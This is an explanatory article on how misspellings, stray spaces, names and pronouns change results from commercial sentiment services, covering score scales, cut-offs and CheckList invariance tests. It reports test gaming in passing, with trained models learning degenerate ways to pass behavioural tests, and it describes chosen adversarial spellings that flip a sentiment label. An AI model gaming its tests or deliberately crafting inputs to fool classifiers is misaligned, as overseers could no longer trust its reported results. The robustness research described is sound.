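# How small changes in spelling, spacing, names and pronouns alter the scores of commercial sentiment-analysis services

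## What a commercial sentiment service returns

Sentiment analysis uses software to estimate whether a text expresses a positive or negative attitude. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM all sell it as a hosted sentiment service. The customer sends text over the internet to the vendor's classifier, which returns a result within a second or so. The result contains a number called the sentiment score, a category called the label (usually positive, negative or neutral), or both.

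In an invented example, a hotel guest writes "The room was terrible but the staff were helpful", and a service returns a score of −0.3 on a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). Another guest writes the same sentence but types "terible", and the score is +0.5, although a human reader would see the same opinion in both. A missing letter can change the score from a real service too, because of the way software breaks up text.

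### From text to score

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that a model treats as single units. In Google Cloud's *Natural Language API Basics*, a token usually corresponds to one word. The reference for IBM's *Natural Language Understanding* shows "With great power comes great responsibility" as six tokens, each with its position and dictionary form ("come" for "comes"). Both vendors document tokens under grammar analysis, a separate function from sentiment analysis, and their sentiment models may split the text differently.

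Next, the program converts the tokens to numbers. *A Comparison of Commercial Sentiment Analysis Services* (Ermakova, Fabian and colleagues, 2023) describes several methods, of which the sentiment lexicon is the easiest to follow. A lexicon is a list of words, each with a polarity and a strength, and the program combines the values of the words it finds. If the lexicon holds −0.8 for "terrible", +0.5 for "helpful" and nothing for the other words, the first guest's sentence adds up to −0.3. "Terible" is an unknown word, a string missing from the model's vocabulary, so the model discards it or replaces it with a placeholder. Only "helpful" then counts, and the misspelled sentence scores +0.5.

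Where do the values in a lexicon come from? One method measures how strongly a word goes together with "good", "nice", "excellent" and "fortunate" in a large body of text, and subtracts the same measure for "bad", "nasty", "poor" and "unfortunate". The strength of association between two words is

log₂ [ P(both words close together) / (P(first word) × P(second word)) ],

which is zero when the two occur together exactly as often as chance would predict. A rare misspelling gives this method very little to count.

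Neural networks learn their numbers from labelled examples. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and the network passes these through a series of layers. Layer *i* computes

xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(Wᵢxᵢ + bᵢ),

where xᵢ is the input, Wᵢ and bᵢ are weights and constants, and fᵢ is a function that is not a straight line. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on the examples. In a classifier, the last layer typically produces one number for each label. A typo changes the input to the first layer, so every later layer computes with altered numbers. If the vocabulary contains pieces of words, "terible" need not vanish, since it can enter as two or three fragments. Whether the score then survives depends on what the network learned about those fragments, and no simple sum will predict it.

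### Two kinds of number

Google and IBM return a score on a scale from negative to positive. Google's score runs from −1.0 to 1.0 and comes with a second number, the magnitude, which measures the amount of emotion in the text, whether positive or negative. In Google Cloud's sample analysis of the Gettysburg Address, the text has a score of 0.2 and a magnitude of 3.6, although the opening sentence alone scores 0.8.

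In a short sample text about music, the name Marvin Gaye occurs twice, once with a score of 0.4 and once with a score of −0.2. Google's overall result for the singer is a score of 0.1, which is the average of the two, and a magnitude of 0.6, which is their sum with the minus sign ignored. Because opposite feelings cancel out in the score but add up in the magnitude, a score near zero can belong to either a neutral text or one with strong mixed feelings, and customers need the magnitude to tell them apart. Google's sample values are a score of 0.1 with a magnitude of 0.0 for neutral text, and a score of 0.0 with a magnitude of 4.0 for mixed text.

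IBM also returns a score from −1 to 1, along with a label. "Thank you and have a nice day!" scores 0.91. The Wikipedia article on Emmanuel Macron scores 0.127 and is labelled positive.

Amazon and Microsoft instead return a confidence score for each label. In AWS's *Sentiment*, part of the guide to Amazon's service Comprehend, a sample text gets 0.95 for positive, 0.03 for mixed, 0.01 for neutral and slightly less than 0.01 for negative, along with the most likely label. AWS's *SentimentScore* defines each figure as the level of confidence in the detection of that sentiment. In AWS's sample output, the sentence "It is a beautiful day in Seattle" gets 0.998 for positive, so a far more enthusiastic sentence could hardly score higher. Microsoft's *Transparency note for Sentiment Analysis* states that the size of a confidence score does not reflect the intensity of the sentiment.

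The services also differ in how much text one result covers. Jisc's *Sentiment Analysis*, a demonstration by the British education technology body that runs all four services side by side, shows sentence-level results for Microsoft and Google and a single result for the whole text for Amazon and IBM. Microsoft scores the document too, and Microsoft gives these rules for its label:

- some positive sentences and the rest neutral: positive
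- some negative sentences and the rest neutral: negative
- at least one of each: mixed
- all neutral: neutral

Under these rules, one sentence can change a document's label. A review with nine positive sentences and one neutral one is positive, but if a typo changes the neutral sentence to negative, the review becomes mixed. Microsoft's two accounts of the document label do not quite match. In the transparency note, the label is the one with the highest confidence score, which would give a single sentence much less influence.

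### Why 0.2 is not always 0.2

A change of 0.2 is a tenth of Google's scale but a fifth of the scale in Microsoft's *Sentiment cognitive skill (v2)*, a discontinued version that returned one number from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). A customer could rescale one range to match the other, but this would not make different services' scores measure the same thing. A 0.2 fall in a Google score suggests a less positive text, whereas a fall in Amazon's confidence from 0.95 to 0.75 suggests a less certain classification of a text whose author may be just as pleased. Amazon's scores for the other labels must then rise by 0.2 in total, and it matters to the customer whether that increase goes to neutral or negative.

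Scales with the same end points can also differ in between. IBM has a separate software library, Watson NLP, which can score the sentiment towards particular things in a text. In a sample from IBM, the word "bed" has a 0.992 probability of negative sentiment, and its score is that probability with a minus sign, −0.992. If the library always works this way, and neutral scores zero as it does in the sample, a text with a 51% probability of being negative scores −0.51. A shift of two percentage points, which gives positive 51%, moves the score to +0.51, across half the scale. An average like Google's has no such jump. IBM defines the score of its hosted service only by its two ends, so a customer cannot tell from the definition which behaviour to expect.

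Therefore, if small edits shift scores by an average of 0.2 at one vendor and 0.1 at another, that does not mean the second vendor's service is twice as stable.

### Cut-offs

Many customers want labels rather than scores, so that they can separate complaints from praise. Someone then has to choose the cut-offs, the scores at which one label ends and the next begins. Ermakova and colleagues took their cut-offs for Google's scores from the company's product demonstration, which treats scores below −0.25 as negative, scores above +0.25 as positive, and everything in between as neutral.

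With these cut-offs, a text that scores −0.26 is negative, but if a stray letter moves the score to −0.24, the text becomes neutral. Another text's score could move from −0.9 to −0.3, a change thirty times as large, and the text would still be negative. A label is therefore most likely to change when the score is close to a cut-off, and counting changed labels can lead to very different conclusions about a service than measuring changes in scores.

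Google Cloud recommends that customers set their own cut-offs for sentiment labels and adjust them after looking at their data. In its example, the cut-off for "clearly positive" starts at 0.25 and is later lowered to 0.15. The Gettysburg Address, which scores 0.2, would become clearly positive after that adjustment with no change to its text. The article on Macron that IBM labels positive scores 0.127, which would fall below both cut-offs.

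Amazon and Microsoft supply ready-made labels, by default choosing the one with the highest confidence. If a text scores 0.48 for positive and 0.47 for neutral, a slight change in the scores can change its label. Microsoft lets customers replace this default with their own thresholds. A low threshold for negative catches more complaints but also produces more false alarms.

### What customers do with the scores

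Hosted sentiment services appeal to companies because they are convenient. Building a classifier requires specialists, data and computing power, whereas a hosted service can be working within an afternoon and charges by use. Ermakova and colleagues put the price of analysing 250,000 texts at $249.50 from Google and $660 from IBM.

Marketing is one of the most common applications in sentiment-analysis research, according to one survey of the field. Firms compare public opinion of their brand with opinion of competitors, and forecast sales of new products from what people write about them. Researchers have used sentiment in online posts to explain or predict sales, profits and share trading. Governments and political organisations use it to gauge voters' mood, and universities analyse student feedback, according to Jisc.

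Some businesses use sentiment labels to decide how to handle individual texts. Microsoft describes a store that uses the service to sort reviews, so that it can answer negative ones within 24 hours and positive ones within a week. If a spelling mistake causes the service to label a complaint as positive, the unhappy customer may wait up to a week for a reply instead of a day. The same mistake might not noticeably affect a monthly average over thousands of posts, provided that such errors go in both directions.

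### What customers cannot see

Customers of these services see the text they submit and the result they get back. Microsoft discloses only one fact about the training data, that they consisted of product and service reviews, and it discloses less about the model. In *What Model is Azure using for Sentiment analysis?*, posted on Microsoft's support forum, Agor (2022) asked for details of the model, hoping to adapt it to a company's own field. A Microsoft moderator replied that Microsoft could not share the exact model or all of its details.

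Customers also may not know when the model last changed. In 2020 Microsoft listed a dated version of its sentiment model, 2020-04-01. But Microsoft says the service uses the latest version unless the customer asks for a particular one, so the same request can reach a different model from one month to the next.

A service can label the same text differently at a later date. In November 2020, Ermakova and colleagues sent 13,519 tweets about American airlines to six services, whose accuracy against human labels ranged from 51.8% to 79.2%. In July 2022 they sent the same tweets to two of the six again. Google's service changed its label for 1,090 of them, about 8%, always from negative to neutral. The old label was correct for 835 of these, the new one for 239, and neither for 16. Google's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 68.9%.

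Nobody had edited those tweets. A slight upward drift in scores near −0.25 would produce this one-way change in labels, but the study counted only labels and does not show how far the scores moved. When testing typos, scoring the original and edited text on the same day helps avoid mistaking a vendor's update for an effect of the edit.

### What the vendors warn about

Microsoft is more candid about its model's limits in its transparency note than the other vendors are in their documents. The model learned from reviews of products and services, so Microsoft expects it to do worse on other kinds of text. For example, it may not rate "Shafali was a strong leader" in a personnel review as positive, since "strong" has no clear positive meaning in product reviews. Accuracy may also be lower for dialects that are rare in the training data. The model may miss sarcasm, and it does not account for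 which sentences in a document matter most. Microsoft gives no general accuracy figure, on the grounds that sentiment is partly subjective and performance depends on the material. It advises against automatic decisions with serious consequences, such as setting an employee's bonus from the sentiment of their customer service conversations.

Google Cloud notes that its service does not distinguish anger from sadness, and that what counts as clearly positive varies between customers. AWS leaves customers to judge from the confidence figures whether a result is accurate enough for their purpose. That advice is reasonable only if high-confidence results tend to be correct.

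Microsoft says that smaller amounts of text give better results, but Jisc cautions that a short sentence may offer too little context for a reliable result. Jisc also warns that a system could mistake a negated sentence such as "I wasn't disappointed" for a complaint.

These difficulties all concern meaning or subject matter. Microsoft's list of limitations does not mention misspellings or stray spaces, and the note addresses names and pronouns at most through a general admission that the model's output may be biased. Microsoft does tell customers to test the service on real data, with all the variation their texts will have in use, which for most customers includes typing errors.

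## When two texts should get the same score, and how three services did on that test

A sentiment service should give "The room was terrible but the staff were helpful" the same label when "terrible" is misspelled as "terible". If the labels differ, the service has made a mistake, and a reader can see this without deciding which label is right. The misspelling is a surface edit, a small change to the written form of a text that should leave its sentiment unchanged. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, checked whether the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon gave the same result after such edits, and called this an invariance test.

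### The invariance test

Let x be a text and x′ its edited version. L is the label and s the score that the service returns. The service passes if

L(x′) = L(x) and |s(x′) − s(x)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the tester states in advance. With a tolerance of 0.1, a score may move from 0.80 to 0.74 as long as the label stays the same, but a move to 0.65 is a failure. Some tolerance is necessary because a score with several decimals will rarely come through an edit unchanged, and a shift of 0.01 matters to hardly any customer. The failure rate is the share of edited texts on which the service fails.

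The idea comes from software engineering, where it is called metamorphic testing. Programmers often cannot say what a program should output for a given input, but they can say how two outputs should be related. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives the example of a program that squares numbers. A number and its negative have the same square, so if the program returns different results for them, it has a fault. The tester does not have to work out either square to find it.

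Invariance tests are useful for sentiment analysis because correct labels are hard to get. Someone has to read every text, and readers disagree. An invariance test works on any collection of unlabelled tweets, and a script can edit them.

If two texts have the same sentiment but the service gives them different labels, at least one label is wrong. Similarly, if two texts should get the same score, whatever it is, and the service's scores for them differ by 0.3, at least one score is off by 0.15 or more. The test does not show which label or score is wrong, and it may well be the one for the original text.

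A careful tester also sends the original text twice, because a service that can score the same text differently could fail even without an edit. This is a concern with language models. Cho and colleagues took 99,099 tests that language models had failed and ran each one nine more times, and only 28% failed in all ten runs.

### What a pass leaves open

A service passes an invariance test if it gives a text and its edited version the same label, even if that label is wrong. A service that labeled every text neutral would therefore pass every invariance test.

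Cho and colleagues measured how often this happens. They tested three language models, including GPT-4, on sentences that already had sentiment labels, so they could compare the two ways of testing. In 59% of the sentiment tests, the model passed and its answer for the original sentence was right. In another 13%, it passed although that answer was wrong, so the original answer was wrong in nearly one in five passes. (Some of the tests, such as adding a "not", called for a changed result, so this figure is only a rough guide to invariance tests.) In 22% of the tests, the model failed although its original answer was right. Checking the original sentences against their labels would have missed all of those faults.

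Passing becomes even less informative if a developer trains a model on the tests. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) did this in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, and some of their models learned degenerate ways to pass but did very badly on ordinary data. Mixing ordinary examples into the training prevented this. A vendor could therefore lower its failure rate on a published set of tests while selling a worse service, and customers couldn't tell from the failure rate.

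The remedy is to add tests in which the result should change. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, ran both kinds of test on DistilBERT, a small research model, using about 200 short reviews. The model kept its label after 98.5% of typos, but it changed its label after only 28.5% of inserted negations, as in "The movie was not good". A script that inserts negations will produce some odd sentences whose sentiment does not flip, but too few to explain such a low rate. The model may keep its label after typos partly because it is insensitive to small words and small changes.

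### Edits that are hard to judge

The method works only if the edit doesn't change the sentiment. Misspelling "terrible" as "terible" clearly doesn't. Other edits are less clear, and in some cases whether they change it depends on what the customer wants to measure.

A text with a typo should get the same label as the original if a reader would recover the intended word. If a guest means to write "I hate the breakfast here" but drops the h, the result is "I ate the breakfast here", an ordinary neutral sentence. A service that changes its label from negative to neutral is correct, because a human would do the same. In "I ate this hotel, never again", a human would restore the missing letter, so the label should stay negative. A script that deletes letters cannot distinguish these cases. Swapping neighbouring letters is safer because it cannot turn "hate" into "ate", but it can turn "scared"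 into "sacred". A typo can also make the intended word unrecoverable. Cho and colleagues found that one of their scripts had changed "capital" to "apitpul".

Repeated letters are different because people type them on purpose. "The soup was goooood" is more enthusiastic than "The soup was good", so the label should stay positive, and the score may rise but should not fall. For a positive text, a fair test therefore counts a drop beyond the tolerance as a failure and accepts any rise. Amazon's and Microsoft's scores measure confidence, so greater enthusiasm need not raise them.

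Published rules disagree about how capitals should affect a score. Cho and colleagues collected 191 rules for testing language software, 32 of them for sentiment analysis. One says that reversing the case of every letter should leave the result equivalent, while another says that putting nouns and adjectives in capitals should make the sentiment stronger. If a service gives "The room was dirty" and "The ROOM was DIRTY" exactly the same score, it passes for a tester who expects equivalence but fails for one who expects stronger sentiment. When Cho and colleagues applied the second rule to their three language models, the failure rate was 21%. It would be reasonable to require the same label but allow the score to move further from neutral, as with repeated letters.

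Whether two texts that differ only in a pronoun should get the same score depends on the pronouns and on what the score is used for. Changing "He was furious about the delay" to "She was furious about the delay" doesn't change the sentiment, so researchers use such changes to build matched pairs, which are sentences identical except for the word for a person. Changing "I hated the flight" to "He hated the flight" changes whose feeling is reported. The results for these two sentences should differ if an airline wants to know whether the writer is a dissatisfied customer, but not if it wants to know whether anyone disliked the flight.

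Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the services distinguish the writer's opinion from other people's, using sentences such as "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty", in which the writer's opinion should decide the label. Microsoft's service failed on 45.4% of them, Google's on 62.4% and Amazon's on 68.0%. A service that gives "I hated the flight" and "He hated the flight" the same label may therefore be doing so only because it doesn't take into account who hated the flight.

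Names usually carry no sentiment, but a few have a reputation. Changing "Scrooge" to "Martin" in "Our new manager is a real Scrooge" turns an insult into a sentence with little meaning. The names of politicians, celebrities and disgraced companies raise a weaker form of the same problem. Testers can avoid it by swapping ordinary names only for other ordinary names, or by leaving out texts that use a name as a description.

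Bad edits can cause many of the failures that a script reports. Cho and colleagues examined 967 failures by hand, across sentiment analysis and three other tasks, and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed the text too much or too little. The proportion will differ for other edits and other software, but these results are a reason to read a sample of failures before quoting a rate.

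### Typing errors as evidence of mood

A more basic objection to the test is that spelling and names may carry real information about sentiment. Angry people may type faster and correct less, which would make a tweet with a typo slightly more likely to be a complaint. Passengers may name crew members mostly to praise them. A model trained on such texts would learn these patterns, and using them would make it more accurate on average. On this view, a service that shifts its score after a typo is working correctly.

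The argument has some force for texts whose words leave their sentiment unclear. It has much less force for an edited text, because the tester added the typo, so it is not evidence of the writer's mood. The service cannot distinguish a tester's typo from a writer's, however, and its failure on edited texts might in principle come from relying on a correlation that makes it more accurate on other texts. Luz de Araujo and Roth describe the general pattern, in which models exploit correlations in their training data, do well in most cases, and fail where the correlations do not hold.

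The size of the change in score also matters. Suppose a service puts the probability that a tweet is positive at 0.70, and at 0.55 after someone swaps two letters. The odds fall from 0.70/0.30 = 2.33 to 0.55/0.45 = 1.22. This drop would be justified only if swapped letters were about 1.9 times as common in tweets that are not positive as in tweets that are. It would be surprising if typos were that strongly associated with sentiment. The test's tolerance allows for weaker associations.

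Changing a name should also leave the score unchanged because customers want the score to reflect what was written. For example, a hotel chain might compare its receptionists by the sentiment of the reviews that mention them. If reviews in the training data happened to praise people called Sharon, the chain would not want a receptionist called Sharon to score higher for that reason.

### How the CheckList study worked

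Ribeiro and colleagues built CheckList, a method and software tool that prompts testers to write several kinds of test for each ability on a list, such as coping with typos, names or negation. Ribeiro, the lead author, worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft was one of the vendors tested. Ribeiro's co-authors included researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California, Irvine. The paper appeared in July 2020 and won the best paper award at its field's main conference, as VentureBeat reported.

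For the invariance tests, they used unlabelled tweets addressed to airlines, because all three vendors listed social media among the uses of their services. They sent the tweets and their edited versions to Microsoft's Text Analytics, Google Cloud's Natural Language and Amazon's Comprehend in November 2019, and got similar results in April 2020. They made the edits at random, without regard to their effect on the score. A test that searched for the most damaging typo would probably produce much worse results.

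They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, two freely available language models from Google and Facebook. Both were trained to classify sentiment using a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, on which BERT was 92.7% accurate and RoBERTa 94.8%.

Their definition of failure is more lenient than the one above. A service fails only if its prediction changes *and* the probability moves by more than 0.1. To see what this means, treat a probability of positive sentiment above 2/3 as positive, below 1/3 as negative, and anything in between as neutral:

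| Before the edit | After the edit | Label | Movement | CheckList rule | Strict test, tolerance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.64 | positive to neutral | 0.06 | pass | fail |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | positive both times | 0.25 | pass | fail |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | positive to neutral | 0.15 | fail | fail |

The rule makes sense because it excludes texts whose scores were so close to a cut-off that a small change moved them across it. The remaining changes are visible to the customer and more than trivial in size.

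The failure rate also omits the size and direction of score changes. If adding a link lowered every happy tweet from 0.95 to 0.70, the failure rate would be zero, even though each score had fallen by a quarter of the scale. A drop from 0.70 to 0.55 counts the same as a drop from 0.95 to 0.05, which takes a text from strongly positive to strongly negative. The rates also don't distinguish changes towards positive from changes towards negative, so they cannot show whether the errors would cancel out in an average. A published rate of 10% means that at least 10% of the labels changed. The true share may be higher, and the share of texts that would fail the strict test higher still.

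Reporting the average change in score alongside the share of changed labels helps only if the tester measures the right score. In Karanam and Bhargav's test, typos changed 1.5% of DistilBERT's labels and its confidence by 0.0045 on average. Changes in word order changed 3.5% of labels but confidence by only 0.0005 on average, possibly because the model reports its confidence in whichever label it has chosen. A text that goes from 95% positive to 95% negative would then show no change in confidence. Tracking the probability of one fixed label avoids this problem.

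### The results

These are the failure rates, in per cent:

| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Random link or user name added | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Location replaced | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Person's name replaced | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Neutral word replaced | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

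Ribeiro and colleagues chose these tests from a larger set because the failure rates were high, so they are not a fair sample of the text a service might receive. Still, the edits are ordinary. One swap of letters turned "thanks" into "thakns". Another turned "@JetBlue" into "@JeBtlue", which made at least one of the five systems fail, although the airline's name has nothing to do with how the passenger feels.

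The worst single result is Amazon's for links and user names. When the script added a random user name such as "@pi9QDK" or a shortened web address to a tweet, about one prediction in four changed. Links and user names are common on social media, and a random one expresses no opinion. Customers can easily remove them before sending the text, but typos are harder to remove.

Google's service did worst on locations and names. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet asking JetBlue to be the first to fly there is a fair test, because the writer's enthusiasm for the airline stays the same. Replacing "Jon" with "Sean" in a thank-you to United is also fair. It is less clear that swapping neutral words is fair. One swap changed "the nightmare continues" to "our nightmare continues", which is slightly more personal, so a purist might accept a different score.

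Microsoft had the lowest failure rate of the three services on every edit. Google and Amazon were about level on typos, but one did better on links and the other on names. A label in the released test files suggests that each test had 500 cases, and most of the rates fit that number. (The rates for names do not, presumably because fewer tweets contain one.) With 500 cases, a rate of 10% has a margin of error of just under three percentage points either way. The difference between Google and Amazon on typos is therefore too small to be meaningful, but Microsoft's lower rate is probably real.

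Finer comparisons are risky because the rule applies to probabilities, while Google returns a score from −1 to 1. The paper gives the neutral band as 1/3 to 2/3 for BERT and RoBERTa but does not explain how it converted Google's score, and a different conversion would give a different failure rate.

The other feature is that one test case can contain several edited versions of a text. In Luz de Araujo and Roth's formal definition, the model fails the case if its label for any version differs from its label for the original. If each version had an independent 2% chance of causing a failure, a case with ten versions would fail 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18% of the time. The CheckList software can produce several renamed versions of each text. If the tests used several renamed versions of each tweet but only one version with a typo, part of the gap between Google's failure rates of 15.1% for names and 10.2%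 for typos comes from the larger number of renamed versions.

### Research models and identity sentences

Ribeiro and colleagues were surprised that the two research models did better than the commercial services on almost every test that did not depend on recognising neutral text. The services had paying customers and regular maintenance, while the research models had been trained only on film reviews. On the five edits in the table, RoBERTa accounts for most of the research models' advantage. It beat or equalled all three services on four of the edits. BERT beat Google and Amazon on all five, but it beat Microsoft only on typos, and narrowly.

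The research models also had an advantage because they had learned only two labels, positive and negative, and rarely used the middle of the scale. Few of their scores fell close to a cut-off, so a small edit was less likely to change a label. BERT mislabelled 94.6% of plainly neutral sentences, such as "The company is Australian", and RoBERTa mislabelled 81.8%. Google's service got 7.6% of those sentences wrong, Amazon's 4.8% and Microsoft's none.

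The same contrast appears in the simplest test of fairness. Ribeiro and colleagues filled in sentences such as "I am a … woman" with words for race, religion, nationality and sexuality. All three services correctly rated every sentence neutral. BERT always rated the sentences negative when the word was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive when it was "Asian" or "straight".

Ribeiro and colleagues are cautious about the services' success here, writing that the services are "just … not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". Their caution seems right, given that changing a person's name altered up to 15.1% of predictions on real tweets. A bare statement of identity contains no sentiment, so its score is probably well inside the neutral range, where a small change in the score doesn't alter the label. The same change is more likely to alter the label of a tweet with mixed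 feelings, whose score may be near the edge of that range.

Microsoft's service was the most stable of the three, but it failed on every sentence of the type "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which should be positive or neutral. Amazon's also failed on all of them, and Google's failed on 90.4%. When the script added an insult such as "You are lame" to a tweet, Google's result became more positive by over 0.1 in 34.6% of cases, compared with 0.8% for Microsoft's. Even the best service in the comparison by Ermakova and colleagues mislabelled about a fifth of the unedited airline tweets, and a service can pass an invariance test on every text it mislabels.

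### Five hours with Microsoft's team

Ribeiro and colleagues also took the method to the team responsible for Microsoft's service. The team already tested its model on public data sets and its own collections, such as those for negation and emojis, and added examples whenever a customer found a fault. The researchers explained CheckList without showing the tests they had written. In a session of about five hours, the team came up with roughly 30 tests, and there was time to program about 20 of them.

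Many of these overlapped with the researchers' tests, but others were new. The team checked whether the service could detect sentiment in hashtags such as "#IHateYou", where the words run together, and in wishes such as "I wish it was good". It also thought of sentences like "There was no air conditioning", which are complaints only because guests expect air conditioning.

The team found many faults it had not known about and planned to fix them in the next version of the model. VentureBeat reported that the team would use CheckList in its regular work. This is good evidence that an extensively tested commercial service still had undiscovered faults in 2020. The paper gives neither a count of the faults nor failure rates from the session, so it can't be used to tell how many Microsoft went on to fix.

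### Since April 2020

No later run of these tests on the three services is known. A shorter version of the paper, *Beyond Accuracy* (2021), has the same figures and no new measurements. Other researchers used the method, but on models they could run or prompt themselves.

Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021), in *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?*, adapted 18 CheckList tests and applied them to copies of one research model, ALBERT, that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On most tests the copies had similar failure rates, but they generally failed on different texts. If hosted services behave the same way, a vendor's update could change which customers' complaints the service scores wrongly without changing its failure rate.

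*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) tested swapped letters, among other edits, on language models that receive the task as a written instruction. *FLUKE* (2025) covered models from BERT to GPT-5. Spelling edits changed 4.0% of BERT's sentiment results, close to the 5.2% in the CheckList study, even though the two studies used different texts and a different rule for failure. This agreement makes the older figures more credible for the models of their time.

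These results may not describe what customers get now, since Google's service was already labelling some tweets differently by 2022. According to *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of services that detect harmful content, the moderation function of Google's Natural Language service runs on an August 2023 version of PaLM 2, a large language model. It is not publicly known whether the sentiment function changed in the same way.

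Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) released the test texts in their public code repository, *CheckList*, along with the predictions they had collected from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Anyone with an account at the three vendors could easily send the same tweets again and compare each tweet's new label with its old one.

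## Misspellings

The conference poster by Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) shows a film review that Amazon's service rated 100% negative. After the researchers changed "Unfortunately" to "Unf0rtunately", "terrible" to "terrib1e" and "weak" to "wea k", the service rated it 89% positive.

Most typos change scores far less than the edits to the film review did, because the researchers had searched for words and spellings that would move the score. In the CheckList study, random letter swaps produced failure rates of 5.6% to 10.4%.

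### What a typo does to the tokens

Amazon does not disclose how its sentiment model splits text, but a typo can remove a word's sentiment in either of the two common designs.

A model with a fixed word list treats "terrib1e" as an unknown word, like "terible" in the hotel review. It replaces every unknown word, from misspelled insults to rare surnames, with the same placeholder, which therefore carries little sentiment. The remaining words in the review on the poster include "Huge fan", "Oscar award winning performances" and expectations that were "fairly high", which may help to explain why the result moved so far towards positive.

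Nearly all typos produce an unknown word, because possible strings far outnumber real words. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) trained a spelling corrector on 54,000 film reviews containing about 78,000 different words. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible eight-letter strings. A typo occasionally produces another known word, as when "hate" becomes "ate".

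Many newer models use pieces of words, called tokens, instead. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer one is several. *Active typo correction outperforms passive typo correction in GPT-3.5*, an online write-up of an experiment, gives the example of "happy", which was one token in GPT-3.5, while "hapyp" was split into "hap" and "yp". Both pieces are in the vocabulary, so nothing is unknown, but the model no longer uses the numbers it learned for "happy". It can still get the right result if its training text contained the same misspelling, or if the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear.

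Some typos leave most of a word intact when BERT splits it into pieces from its vocabulary. "Robustnesss", with an extra s, becomes "robust", "ness" and "s", which only adds a harmless "s" to the correct version. But "inspird" becomes "ins", "pi" and "rd", which are unrelated to the meaning of "inspired".

The new pieces may also be rare, so that the model has had little training on them. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "asssembly", which can split into "ass" and "sembly". "Sembly" is the rare piece, though "ass" could also distort a sentiment score. Removing such leftover pieces from the vocabulary of the language model Qwen-3-8B reduced the loss caused by typos in a question-answering test from 1.78% to 0.82%. Rare pieces therefore seem to explain about half of the loss in that test, which was fairly small to begin with.

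*TokSuite* (2025) compares ways of splitting text into tokens and reports that typos tend to do more harm when the vocabulary keeps whole words as single tokens. One wrong character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, whereas a vocabulary of smaller pieces splits the correct and misspelled forms more similarly.

*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a study by Benamar and colleagues that measured the effect of misspellings on two French versions of BERT. They compared the numbers the models produced for misspelled words with those for the correct forms. On a scale where identical results score 100%, the average similarity was 19% in legal texts, 27% in emails and 39% in medical texts.

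### Which words matter most

A typo in "the" rarely changes a sentiment label. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) measured how a typo's effect depends on the word it appears in, in *Adv-BERT*. They trained BERT to label sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of film-review sentences, as positive or negative. For each token they computed a gradient, which estimates how quickly the model's error grows as the numbers for that token change. A word with a large gradient strongly influences the result.

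They then put keyboard typos into the most influential words, the least influential words or random words. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent:

| Maximum typos per sentence | Most influential words | Random words | Least influential words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 86.1 | 91.7 |
| 2 | 62.3 | 80.6 | 90.4 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 87.2 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 39.3 | 83.9 |

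A single typo in the most influential word cost 23.9 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points in the least influential word. Even ten typos in uninfluential words did less harm than one typo in an influential one. (Random words overtake influential words in the last row because the program kept returning to influential words that it had already misspelled.)

The influential words are mostly the ones a reader would expect. Li and colleagues found that "bad", "awful", "stupid", "worst" and "terrible" were prominent among the influential words in negative reviews. Misspelling "it's" as "ut's" in "it's a charming and often affecting journey" did not change BERT's label, since the praise is in "charming".

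The fall from 92.9% to 86.1% in the column for random words overstates the harm from ordinary typing. The program picked the word at random, but it tried several typos in that word and counted an error if any of them changed the label. A single typo in a random word would do less harm.

Sun and colleagues also asked ten people to look for typos in 100 sentences, with three seconds for each. Each sentence had one typo. Participants noticed it in about 16 sentences when it was in the most influential word, and in about 20 when it was in the least influential. A typo like "ut's" catches the eye because "it's" is so familiar. The difference is small, but the low totals matter to anyone who skims customer feedback, because a quick look will miss most typos, including the ones that change labels.

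### Random edits and chosen edits

The CheckList study used random edits, which resemble ordinary typing errors. A chosen edit is one that somebody selected, after querying the service repeatedly, because it changes the score.

If four of a sentence's 200 possible one-letter typos change its label, a random typo has a 2% chance of changing it, but a person who can try all 200 is certain to find one that does. The same service can therefore have a failure rate of 2% in a study that uses random typos and 100% in a study that searches for typos that change the label.

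In symbols, let x be a text and x′ an edited version, and let c(x′) be 1 if the service labels the edited version correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then

accuracy under random edits = average over x of [average over x′ of c(x′)],

accuracy under chosen edits = average over x of [minimum over x′ of c(x′)].

Pruthi and colleagues tested BERT on film reviews, counting a review as correct only if no permitted edit produced a wrong label. One chosen single-character edit reduced accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two reduced it to 24.6%. The edits altered only the inner letters of words, and readers could still follow the text. In a check of 50 edited reviews that the model had mislabelled, the sentiment was intact in 48, compared with 49 of 50 unedited reviews.

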